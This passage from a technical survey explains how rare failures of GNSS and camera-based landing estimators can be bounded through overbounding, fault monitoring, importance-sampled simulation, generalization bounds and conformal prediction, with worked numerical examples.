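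Bruce DeCleene proved in 2000 that bounds of this kind still hold when independent errors are added together, if the error distributions are symmetric around zero and have a single peak. Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* calls his paper a key starting point. Real errors often break these conditions, so Rife, Pullen and colleagues (2004), in *Paired overbounding and application to GPS augmentation*, use two curves, one shifted left and one right, each bounding one side of a biased or lopsided distribution. Blanch, Liu and Walter (2021), in *Gaussian Bounding Improvements and an Analysis of the Bias-Sigma Tradeoff*, compute such pairs by linear programming and use them to find Gaussian bounds for satellite clock and orbit errors. A larger shift allows a narrower curve, and the best balance between the two depends on the application.

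A Gaussian has to be very wide to cover a heavy tail. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) combines a Gaussian with a heavier-tailed Cauchy curve. For symmetric errors with one peak, this reduces the average vertical protection level by 15 percent compared with a single Gaussian. For other heavy-tailed errors, the reduction is 21 to 47 percent compared with two existing methods.

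These results apply to errors at a single moment. A Kalman filter also combines measurements over time, and errors close together in time are usually correlated. According to *Overbounding GNSS INS Integration with Unknown Gauss Markov Error Parameters* (2020), the existing single-moment bounds are not guaranteed to hold in that case.

### What makes the bounds credible

An overbound is a theorem about a distribution, but nobody has directly observed that distribution's one-in-ten-million tail. Inside GNSS notes that none of the techniques solves the problem of not knowing the true errors. Engineers rely instead on two other kinds of evidence.

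Physical knowledge can help justify extrapolating from common errors to rare ones. A distance error in satellite navigation is the sum of errors from separate sources, such as the satellite's clock, its orbit, the atmosphere and reflections near the receiver. Engineers can study each source over years of recordings and often know what limits the size of its error. But what they learn in one setting may not hold in another. Inside GNSS's *Tight Position Bounding for Automotive Integrity* explains that methods from aviation do not transfer directly to cars, partly because a standard way of removing the atmospheric error amplifies noise and reflections.

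The other is fault monitoring, which is needed because an overbound describes only equipment that is working normally. A broken satellite clock can produce an error of any size, and no reasonable Gaussian covers such errors. A receiver that sees more satellites than it needs can check for faults by computing its position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time, and comparing the results. Ground stations also watch for faults. As *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) notes, error bounds alone do not identify which measurement is faulty.

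The risk from faults is the probability of a fault times the probability that the monitor misses it. If one approach in 100,000 has a dangerous fault and the monitor misses one such fault in 1,000, the risk is one in 100 million, a tenth of the landing camera's target. The Gaussian bound then has to cover only the normal errors.

### Protection levels for cameras

Researchers have tried to give camera-based navigation the same protection. According to *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (2024), this kind of monitoring is well established for satellite navigation but has received little attention for visual navigation. Li and Waslander (2019), in *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*, compute protection levels for drones that find their position by matching image features. On a public set of drone recordings,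 these bounds were significantly more reliable than the commonly used bounds of three standard deviations. Their position estimate comes from an explicit optimization, though, so they could adapt the satellite method to it.

A neural network that estimates position directly from an image has no separate measurements to compare. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) points out that earlier methods for cameras and laser scanners analyze feature-matching errors, so they don't apply directly to such networks. The paper instead uses a network to model the position error from the camera image and a three-dimensional map, and combines its outputs with robust statistics, which limit the influence of outliers. This produces a protection level for each image, but the error model is also learned, so it needs validation too.

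The runway method of Bruvik and colleagues is closer to the satellite approach because it has four separate corners to compare, but it lacks a measured fault probability. If the developers know only that the network misread the scene in none of 1,000 approaches, its fault probability could be as high as 0.3 percent. To keep undetected faults to one in ten million approaches, the monitor could then miss no more than one fault in 30,000, and showing that would require testing it on about 90,000 faults without a miss.

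### When rare errors have a different cause

Extrapolation works only if the rare errors come from the same mechanism as the common ones. Sea levels may meet this condition, because a record flood is often caused by a stronger version of the storms that raise the water every winter. Some camera errors meet it too. Haze blurs the far end of the runway, and as the haze thickens, both the blur and the position error grow.

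Suppose the network mistakes a straight, wet road 150 meters to the side for the runway. The error jumps from the usual half a meter to 150 meters, with nothing in between. The ordinary errors come from slight inaccuracies in locating the runway's corners, so their sizes don't indicate how often the network picks the wrong object.

If one approach in 5,000 offers such a road, 1,000 test approaches have an 82 percent chance of including none. The developers might then fit a tail to their ordinary errors and correctly find that these exceed 5 meters only once in 20 million approaches. The real failure probability would still be about one in 5,000, or 2,000 times the target. In general,

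P(failure) ≤ P(right object, error above 5 m) + P(wrong object).

The fitted tail addresses only the first term. The developers still have to bound the second by counting cases, and zero cases in 1,000 approaches give the same upper bound as before, 0.3 percent.

Extreme value theory does not solve this problem, even though it ignores ordinary errors. In the mixture of two Gaussians, about 28 of 10,000 errors exceed a threshold of 3 meters, and on average fewer than one of these comes from the rare source. The rare source produces most of the errors only above about 4 meters, where the sample contains one or two values. Developers would need far more data to use a threshold high enough to isolate the rare source's tail.

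A fault monitor may not help either. The consistency check of Valentin and colleagues rejects corners that fit no possible aircraft position. It can catch one badly placed corner, much as a satellite navigation receiver can catch one faulty satellite. But if the estimator mistakes a road with parallel edges for the runway, all four corners can move together and remain perfectly consistent. To detect this error, the aircraft needs position information that doesn't depend on the image, such as a satellite fix accurate enough to tell the road from the runway.

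The developers can at least test an extrapolation where they have data, by fitting the tail to the errors from 100 approaches and checking how well it predicts the largest errors in the other 900. They should also find the cause of each large error, since a single tail fitted to errors from both haze and misread markings doesn't describe either kind.

A different measure might make it possible to extrapolate to confusions. If the network scores every candidate runway in the image, the developers could record the gap between the real runway's score and the highest score among the other candidates. The gap shrinks to zero as the network approaches a wrong choice, so small gaps would reveal near-confusions, just as hard braking reveals near-collisions. But this works only if the gap shrinks gradually from one scene to the next. If the network abruptly scored an unfamiliar road far above the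 real runway, there would be no earlier small gaps to warn of the error.

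## Can simulation count failures too rare to meet in physical tests?

A flight test may never encounter a wet road that looks like a runway, but a simulator can place one beside every airport. The simulator renders the image a camera would record from a chosen position in chosen weather, and the estimator computes a position from that image. The simulator also provides the exact true position for comparison. Many computers can run these simulated landing approaches at the same time.

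*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. *Falsification* looks for any input that makes the system fail. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing input with the highest probability in service. *Failure probability estimation* adds up the probabilities of all failing inputs.

Falsification algorithms usually search for worse and worse cases by following a measure such as the distance between the position error and the alert limit. The failure they find may require a mix of glare, fog and worn paint that no aircraft will ever meet. Finding the most likely failure helps developers decide what to fix first, but its probability can be far lower than the total probability of failure. If 1,000 different conditions each cause a failure in one approach out of a billion, the total is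 one in a million, ten times the landing target.

The simplest way to estimate the total is to draw conditions as often as they occur in service and count the failures. After *n* runs, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a small *p*, that is a relative error of about 1/√(np), so an error of 10 percent takes

n = 100/p

runs, enough to produce about 100 failures. A failure probability of one in 100,000 takes ten million runs, and the landing target takes a billion. If a simulated approach lasts a minute, 1,000 computers would need almost two years. They could complete 30 million approaches, enough for a failure-free test to support the target, in three weeks. That is feasible once, but not after every retraining.

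### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of condition *x* in service, and let f(x) be 1 if the estimator fails in that condition and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

p = Σ P(x) f(x).

Now suppose the simulator draws conditions with different probabilities, Q(x). Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over conditions drawn from Q, in which each failure is weighted by P(x)/Q(x). Developers can therefore simulate dangerous conditions far more often than they occur, because the weights correct for the difference. This method, called *importance sampling*, gives the correct p on average, provided that Q gives some probability to every condition in which the estimator can fail.

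Suppose a low sun shines straight into the camera in one approach out of 10,000, the estimator fails in 10 percent of those approaches, and it never fails otherwise. The failure probability is one in 100,000. The developers put a low sun in half of their simulated approaches, so each failure there has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 1,900 runs, about 950 have a low sun and about 95 end in failure, which gives

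95 × 0.0002 / 1,900 = 0.00001.

The relative error is 10 percent, for which plain simulation needs ten million runs.

The ideal Q would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability in service. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would be enough to find p, but choosing this Q requires knowing p and every failing condition in advance. The *cross-entropy method* instead moves toward the ideal Q in steps. It simulates a batch, keeps the worst few percent of runs, shifts Q to make similar cases more likely, and repeats until failures are common.

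### A confident underestimate

Suppose the estimator also mistakes a wet road for the runway in one approach out of 5,000, always in ordinary light. The true failure probability is then 21 in 100,000. The developers don't know about the problem, and there is an 83 percent chance that none of their 950 ordinary runs includes this error. In that case they again report one in 100,000, give or take 10 percent, when the true figure is 21 times as high. If one run does include the error, that failure has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate about a hundredfold.

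More runs of this kind would eventually expose the road, but a more concentrated Q may never expose it. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a single input with a standard Gaussian distribution and a failure region on each side. For instance, suppose the system fails when the input is above 4 or below −3, and the simulator draws inputs from a Gaussian centered on 4. After 1,000 runs, the estimated failure probability is about 3 in 100,000, with an apparent error of 7 percent. The true value is 44 times higher, because most failures lie below −3, where this simulator draws an input about once in a trillion runs. The developers would be unlikely to detect the problem from any statistic computed from the runs.

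To address this, Arief and colleagues train a classifier to draw a boundary around the failure region. Its errors can only make the region too large, so the result is an upper bound on the failure probability. Their proof requires that making a condition more extreme never turns a failure into a success. A camera-based estimator can easily violate this assumption, since thicker fog may hide a road that the network would otherwise mistake for the runway.

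Other methods spread their samples more widely. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a heavy-tailed distribution in an example with three failure regions, the third of which adaptive methods can easily miss. Wider sampling makes finding a region more likely but does not ensure it. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out, methods that do not cover all possible scenarios cannot guarantee how a system will perform.

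### A runway detector in a flight simulator

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to a neural network that detects runways in camera images. Using the flight simulator X-Plane, they varied the angle of descent from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They assumed that descent angles in service follow a Gaussian with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that the detector is needed more often at short distances. They counted a run as a failure if the network did not detect the runway.

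Because rendering images is slow, the method fits a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts whether the detector will fail. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every combination of angle and distance. Each round adds three simulator runs: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. All three choices favor likely conditions. After the last round, the method evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 points, weights each point by its assumed probability in service, and adds up the weights of the predicted failures.

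The detector failed in 571 of 999 runs. The estimated failure probability was 0.58 percent, and it had settled after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 runs and would need about 17,000 runs to reach a relative error of 10 percent.

The detector's true failure probability is unknown, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the method was off by less than 1 percent. In another experiment, on a problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 runs, the method had an average error of 4 percent when it chose points in all three ways, compared with 94 percent when it chose them only on the boundary.

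The study demonstrates the method's efficiency well, but does not yet test it on rare failures. A probability of 0.58 percent per image is high enough to measure by plain simulation, and a missed runway is less dangerous than a wrong position, because the crew may notice that the estimate is missing. The study also used only two inputs. With six inputs and the same spacing, the grid would have about 16 million billion points, so the method would need another way to add up the failures. Moss and colleagues expect that it can be extended to inputs such as roll angle, weather and time of day. In 2023 they were already using it to supplement the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

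### Replacing the camera with a model of its errors

A network trained on photographs may respond differently to rendered images than to real ones. A *perception error model* avoids rendering. It uses a few facts about the scene, such as an obstacle's distance, to predict how likely the real perception system is to make an error. The simulator then samples errors with those probabilities and passes them to the control system.

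In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) built such a model for an obstacle detector trained on real traffic photographs. They recorded which of 37,498 labeled obstacles the detector found, then trained a small network to predict detection from 14 numbers describing each obstacle's type, position, rotation and visibility. In the driving simulator CARLA, one car followed another at 70 km/h, starting 15 meters behind. When the front car stopped, the rear car had to detect it and brake. A gap below 2 meters counted as a crash.

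They learned a sampling rule that depends on the current state of the simulation. The simulated detector keeps its usual accuracy at long distances, and the rule makes misses more likely as the gap closes. For comparison, they tried a crude rule that gives the detector a 50 percent chance of seeing the car at every moment.

| Sampling rule | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
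| Plain simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 percent detection | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| 50 percent detection | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned, depends on distance | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The crude rule causes the most crashes, but almost all of them include long series of misses at distances where a miss does no harm. Such series practically never happen, so these crashes get tiny weights. With 100 runs, the crude rule's estimate was about 33 orders of magnitude below the learned rule's, but its standard error was less than a fifth of the estimate, so developers who saw only the crude result would have no reason to distrust it.

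The learned rule's estimate is also hard to believe for real cars. Given the 14 numbers, the model treats misses at successive moments as independent, so it multiplies many small probabilities and produces a tiny one. But a real detector that misses a car because of its unusual paint will probably miss it again a twentieth of a second later. If one car in a million were always invisible to the detector, the crash probability would be at least one in a million, which is 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their 14 numbers leave out weather, time of day and reflections, and that the model includes no false detections.

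*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) develops state-dependent sampling further and checks it against known failure rates in four simulated systems: a balancing pendulum, a car at a crosswalk, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and an F-16's ground-collision system. The failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs per trial, the method's estimates were off by 6 to 18 percent on average, compared with 28 to 81 percent for plain simulation.

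The pendulum can fall left or right, but a version of the cross-entropy method that ignored the pendulum's current angle learned to push it only one way and missed the other failure region. Its estimates were 54 percent too low on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points between trials. The state-dependent rule finds both kinds of fall because it pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans.

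Such checks become impractical at stricter targets. The reference value for the pendulum came from ten million plain runs, which contained about 200 failures, so the value is uncertain by about 7 percent. Checking an estimate at the landing target with the same precision would take about two billion runs.

### A guarantee for weighted samples

The usual confidence bounds assume that every failure counts the same, so they don't apply to weighted failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that does. They draw a share α of the runs from a suspected failure region and the rest from the conditions expected in service. This *defensive mixture* limits every weight to W = 1/(1 − α). After N runs, with confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

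Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z is the importance-sampling estimate and V is the variance of the weighted outcomes. The bound holds even if the suspected region misses some of the failures.

In the low-sun example, with 1,900 runs, half of them drawn from service conditions, the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 0.9 percent. This is above the true value of 0.021 percent, which the simple estimate missed, but it is 900 times the estimate. Nearly all of the bound comes from the last term, which allows for failures that by chance did not occur in the runs in ordinary conditions. If 1,900 runs of plain simulation produced no failures, they would give a tighter bound of 0.16 percent.

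The last term is always more than 8.6/N at this confidence level, so supporting the landing target with this formula would take at least 86 million runs, almost three times as many as plain simulation needs when no failures occur. The method is more useful when failures occur and developers want a bound close to the actual rate. In the best case, its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the margin of a plain test with failures shrinks only as 1/√N.

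Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a braking car and a small drone, with failure probabilities of about 0.8 and 1.4 percent. These probabilities are roughly 100,000 times the landing target. For the car, the bound approached the true value faster than one from plain simulation. For the drone, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent from plain simulation. The gain was small because the suspected region did not contain all the failures.

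DNV, the certification company that took part in the work, says in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the guarantee still depends on a sufficiently realistic simulator and an appropriate choice of operating conditions.

### What the result is conditional on

Importance sampling needs P(x), the frequency of each condition in service, and any error in P carries over into the estimated failure probability. Suppose a detector fails whenever the descent is steeper than 5 degrees, and descent angles are normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees. If the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees, the detector fails on about 3 approaches in 100,000. If it is 0.6, the detector fails on about 43. A 20 percent increase in the assumed standard deviation multiplies the failure probability by 14. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends largely on the assumed frequencies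 and recommend learning these from flight data. But flight data contain few unusually steep approaches, so developers have to extrapolate, as they do when they fit a tail to the errors themselves.

The simulator must also reproduce whatever makes the estimator fail. Suppose it cannot render water on the lens, and water causes a failure in one approach out of 50,000. This failure will never appear in simulation, however many approaches the developers run. In general, if a condition missing from the simulator causes failures in service with probability *q*, the total failure probability in service is at least *q*.

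Only evidence from outside the simulator can put an upper bound on q. The 1,000 real approaches without a failure limit it to 0.3 percent, so the upper bound stays at about 0.3 percent even after 30 million simulated approaches without a failure. To justify a tighter bound, the developers have to argue that the simulator includes every relevant condition, which is difficult when nobody has thought to list some of them.

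Whether a simulator is good enough depends on what it is used for. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test automated driving, said that a simulator suitable for testing a car's planning or control may be unsuitable for testing its perception.

### Comparing simulated and real results

Researchers usually check a simulator by giving the same system matching real and simulated scenes. Some compare a detector's accuracy on real and simulated footage, and others repeat simulated scenarios with a real vehicle. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 105 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in perception, 56 of them about cameras.

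*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that developers who test with artificial rain should check whether it worsens perception in the same way as real rain, instead of relying on the rainfall rate set on the equipment. The same check makes sense for rain rendered in simulation.

Simulated and real tests can agree on most results even if they have no failures in common. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), researchers recreated simulated car interiors in a real vehicle, using objects such as a phone, a drink can and a baby seat. Across 53 pairs of images, the system was right in both or wrong in both for 89 percent of the features they compared. The paper takes this as support for using simulation in early-stage validation, which seems reasonable. But a system would also reach 89 percent if it failed on 5.5 percent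 of the features in simulation and on an entirely separate 5.5 percent in the real car.

As failures become rarer, overall agreement between a real system and its simulation becomes weaker evidence that the simulation predicts failures correctly. If each fails once in 10,000 approaches, they agree on 99.98 percent of approaches even if they never fail on the same one. Developers should therefore measure agreement on failures separately.

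A driving scenario may be safe in a fast, simplified simulator and fail in a slower, more detailed one, or the other way round. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran the same scenarios in both kinds of simulator. Its method learns to predict when the two results will match, and uses the detailed simulator whenever a match is doubtful. The study compares simulators only with each other, so it does not measure the gap to reality. Differences between simulated and real outcomes may well cluster in dangerous scenarios, because a small difference in braking or perception seems more likely to change the outcome of a near-collision than of an uneventful drive.

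Simulated and real test results can also agree even when the network relies on different evidence in each. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) points out that realistic images do not rule this out. A landing network might find simulated runways by their perfectly sharp edges and real ones by their painted markings. It would be right in both settings on a clear day, but worn paint would cause failures only on real runways.

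Moss and colleagues suggest flight-testing a representative sample of the simulated points that are safe to fly. Suppose the landing developers randomly choose 30 approaches in which the simulated estimator failed and fly them with a pilot ready to take over. If the real estimator fails in all 30, the developers can be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of the simulated failures are real. To look for failures that the simulator misses, they have to fly approaches that it predicts to be safe.

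## What do generalization bounds and conformal prediction guarantee?

Generalization bounds and conformal prediction don't require an assumption about the shape of the tail, as tail fitting does, or the frequency of every condition in service, as importance sampling does. A *generalization bound* is an upper limit on an estimator's failure rate on new data, calculated from its results on the training data and a measure of the model's complexity. Conformal prediction builds its intervals from the estimator's errors on held-out data. In their basic forms, both methods hold for any distribution of errors, provided that the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones.

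### Bounds from training data

The simplest generalization bound starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. Suppose an estimator fails in a share *p* of all cases and in a share *p̂* of *n* independent ones. If the developers fixed the estimator before they saw those cases, then

P(p − p̂ > ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Training breaks this condition, because the developers choose the network that does best on the training data. They can restore the guarantee by making it hold for every network they could have chosen. If there are *M* of them, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is at most M times as large. Setting M × e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

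p ≤ p̂ + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

A small network might have one million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number. It then has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. With 10,093 training images, the number Valentin and colleagues used for their runway network, the square root is about 33. The bound on the network's failure rate on new images is therefore about 3,300 percent, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 100 percent.

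If the network makes no errors in training, the bound tightens to (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n, which is still far too loose. At 95 percent confidence, it is about 22 million/n, compared with the familiar 3/n, so showing that the network meets the landing target would take about 220 trillion training approaches.

Large networks often do well on new data, so the bound is far too pessimistic. It has to cover every possible setting of the parameters, including those that merely memorize the training images. Researchers have tried to tighten it by measuring complexity in other ways, such as by the size of the parameter values or how far the network can be compressed. If the developers could describe the trained network in only 10,000 bits, using a code they chose in advance, a million training approaches without a failure would limit the failure probability to 0.7 percent. A million held-out approaches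 without a failure would limit it to 0.0003 percent, because the developers would be testing only one network.

### What Hoeffding's inequality costs on held-out data

For a fixed estimator, M is 1 and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. To limit the error of the estimated failure share in both directions at 95 percent confidence, the developers need

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

independent samples. That is about 18,400 for a precision of 1 percentage point and 184 million for 0.01 points. For a precision of one in ten million, it's 184 trillion.

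A test without failures needs only 30 million approaches to support the same figure. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to hold for every failure rate, including 50 percent, where the number of failures varies most from test to test, while it hardly varies when failures are very rare. After 1,000 approaches without a failure, the one-sided inequality gives an upper bound of 3.9 percent, compared with 0.3 percent from the exact calculation.

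Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for quantities other than failure counts. It applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as position error divided by 5 meters and capped at 1. No simple exact formula exists for an average like this.

### What EASA's projects found

EASA explored guarantees for neural networks in two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used visual landing guidance as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a camera system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second project and summarizes the first.

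They treat a guarantee as invalid if developers evaluate several models on the test set without careful control. Performance on unseen data also depends on whether the inputs fit the distribution identified during development, so the aircraft needs a way to recognize inputs that don't.

The guarantee must also hold for the network that runs on the aircraft. Engineers often convert a network for the onboard hardware, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits, and a bound for the original network does not directly apply to the converted one. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) therefore computes the final certification results on the converted network.

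EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* comes from the same research project that examined tools for judging data sets. Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis carried out the project for the regulator over two years and tried generalization bounds on three aviation tasks:

- **Air traffic control speech.** A network transcribes controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most 10 percent wrong words despite noise and different accents.
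- **Damage inspection.** A vision system looks for dents and lightning strikes on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95 percent.
- **Collision avoidance.** A network reproduces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones away from other aircraft.

The team first tried several generalization bounds on small models and data sets, then applied them to the aviation tasks. The bounds behaved differently depending on the network's architecture, so results from one method did not carry over easily to others. Some bounds gave precise limits on the gap between training performance and performance on new data for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive.

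The MLEAP team also warns that some measures based on the size of the parameters correlate negatively with generalization. A developer who used such a measure to choose between networks would tend to pick the worse one. Because the bounds depend on assumptions about data quality, the team recommends supplementing them with other evidence, including hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction.

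These findings offer little support for using complexity-based bounds as the main evidence for a camera network.

### Intervals from held-out errors

Suppose the landing developers set aside 99 approaches for calibration. In each one, at 500 meters before touchdown, they compare the estimated sideways position with the reference and record the size of the error. The 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 1.4 meters. If the next estimate puts the aircraft 2.0 meters right of the centerline, they report an interval from 0.6 to 3.4 meters.

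This interval has a 90 percent chance of containing the true position if the 99 old errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, and the interval contains the true position if the new error is among the smallest 90. Ties between errors can only raise the 90 percent chance. Independent cases from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability also allows some dependence between cases.

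This method is called *split* conformal prediction because it separates the calibration data from the training data. For *n* calibration errors and an allowed miss rate α, the half-width of the interval is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The derivation doesn't use the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the network. A poor network simply gets wide intervals.

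Since there are only n errors to choose from, k cannot exceed n. This requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

To guarantee a miss rate of 1 percent with a finite interval, conformal prediction needs at least 99 calibration cases. The landing target requires at least 9,999,999. With fewer cases, only an infinitely wide interval meets the guarantee. With exactly the minimum number, the half-width equals the largest calibration error, so the interval stays within the 5-meter alert limit only if none of the errors exceeds 5 meters, which is in effect a test without failures.

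The minimum miss rate also depends on what counts as a case. Durand and colleagues kept a certification set of 3,488 real runway images away from their developers, and never split images of the same landing between training and certification. If the images were exchangeable with those in service, they would support a miss rate as low as one in 3,489. But they came from only nine flights. If each flight counts as one case, the minimum is one in ten, whereas their example required at most one failure in 10,000 approaches.

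### An average over calibration sets

Conformal prediction needs ten million approaches, while a test without failures needs 30 million, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average. The 90 percent in the example is an average over all the sets of 99 approaches that the developers might have collected. If their own set contains unusually small errors, the intervals will be too narrow for as long as they use it.

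The coverage varies between calibration sets. According to *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023), if the errors have a continuous distribution, the coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − h and h, where h is (n + 1)α rounded down. For n = 99 approaches and a miss rate α of 10 percent, the average coverage is 90 percent and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. About one in 17 such calibration sets gives coverage below 85 percent.

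The variation is more serious at the landing target, where the minimum of 9,999,999 approaches leaves a 37 percent chance that the true miss rate is above one in ten million. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 30 million approaches, the same number that the zero-failure bound requires.

### An average over cases

Coverage is also an average over conditions. Suppose one approach in ten takes place at dusk and the rest by day. An interval that always contains the true position by day and never at dusk has 90 percent coverage.

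The developers can calibrate separately for each condition, but each condition then needs at least 1/α − 1 cases of its own. With 20 approaches in fog at night, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is one in 21. They can also divide each error by the network's predicted standard deviation before sorting, so that the intervals widen when that standard deviation is larger. This often brings coverage closer to the target in each condition but doesn't ensure it, because the predicted standard deviation may be too small at dusk, for example.

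No method can guarantee coverage in every individual condition without further assumptions. Suppose a narrow range of sun angles occurs in one approach out of a million. A calibration set of 1,000 approaches has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no such approach. The calibration data would then look the same whether the errors in that range were half a meter or 50 meters. To guarantee 90 percent coverage there for every possible distribution, an interval would have to allow for errors of 50 meters, 500 meters, or more. Any narrow range of conditions might have such large errors, so the intervals would have to be uselessly wide everywhere.

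To rule this out, the developers have to assume that neighboring conditions produce similar errors. That is reasonable for haze, but not for a sudden confusion such as the wet road.

Averaging also matters when a monitor accepts or rejects the camera's estimate based on the interval's width. Suppose the miss rate is 1 percent and the monitor withholds the estimate whenever the half-width exceeds 5 meters. An undetected error above 5 meters then occurs in at most 1 percent of all approaches. But if the monitor withholds the estimate in half of the approaches, the rate among the rest could be 2 percent.

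### Locating an object in an image

Yang and Pavone apply conformal prediction to an object's *pose*, its position and orientation relative to the camera. They start with a network that detects known points on the object, such as its corners. For each point, the network outputs a map of the probability that the point lies at each pixel.

For every calibration image, they multiply the distance between the true point and the most probable pixel by the probability at that pixel. The product is large when the network is confidently wrong. They take the largest product over all the points as the image's score, which lets a single threshold cover all the points at once. In a new image, the threshold gives a circle around each predicted point, and the circles are larger where the network is less certain. (A second version uses ellipses.)

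They then find the set of poses that would place every point inside its circle. If the circles contain all the true points, this set contains the true pose, so it has the same coverage as the circles. The set has an awkward shape, so they average poses sampled from it to get one estimate. A further calculation, which takes about eight seconds per image, bounds how far the true pose can be from that estimate.

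The tests used 1,214 images of eight objects on a table, including the 200 used for calibration. For target coverages of 90 and 60 percent, measured coverage was generally within 5 percentage points of the target and mostly above it. Including the calibration images makes the agreement look slightly better than it is, because the threshold covers about 90 percent of them by construction.

Whenever the set contained the true pose, the worst-case bound was larger than the actual error, as the theory requires. Many of the bounds were reasonably tight, but some allowed a rotation error of 180 degrees, which puts no limit on the object's orientation. Such a bound can be useless to a robot that needs to grasp the object, even when the coverage guarantee is valid.

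Yang and Pavone also explain why the images can count as exchangeable. The people who collected them divided the hemisphere above the objects into equal pieces and took at most one image from each. Frames from a single video would not be exchangeable. The argument covers new images collected in the same way, but not images from a robot arm that always approaches from one side, because the arm sees a different mix of views.

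The runway network of Valentin and colleagues also locates points before a geometric calculation finds the aircraft's position, so the same construction could give a set of possible positions. Calibrating it would require many separate landing approaches, and at 90 percent coverage the set would still miss the true position on one approach in ten.

### Bounding a state that nobody measured

Conformal prediction needs ground truth for the calibration cases. The method in *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) avoids this by using only control inputs and sensor readings, but it requires knowing exactly how the sensors respond to the state.

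The method first learns a box for the sensor readings at each moment, based on the earlier inputs. A linear program chooses the boxes, trading off keeping them small against letting training runs fall outside them. The method then enlarges each box by the possible sensor noise and works backward to the states that could have produced such readings. The sensor response has to be linear, and different states must give different readings when there is no noise. Otherwise the set of possible states may be infinitely large.

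Pantazis and Chong's guarantee comes from the training data, as in a generalization bound, but it measures complexity by how many training runs are needed to reproduce the learned boxes, rather than by the number of possible models. This count must include every run that left its boxes. If a few runs out of thousands are enough, the result can't depend much on the others, and a new run will probably fit too. The bound limits the chance that, at any moment in a new run, the true state lies outside its set or the set exceeds its learned size limit.

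The experiment simulated a nonlinear system with two state variables over 16 time points. It used 500, 1,000 or 2,000 runs for training and 2,500 new ones for testing, and was repeated 15 times. With more training runs, violations became rarer and the bound came closer to the observed rate.

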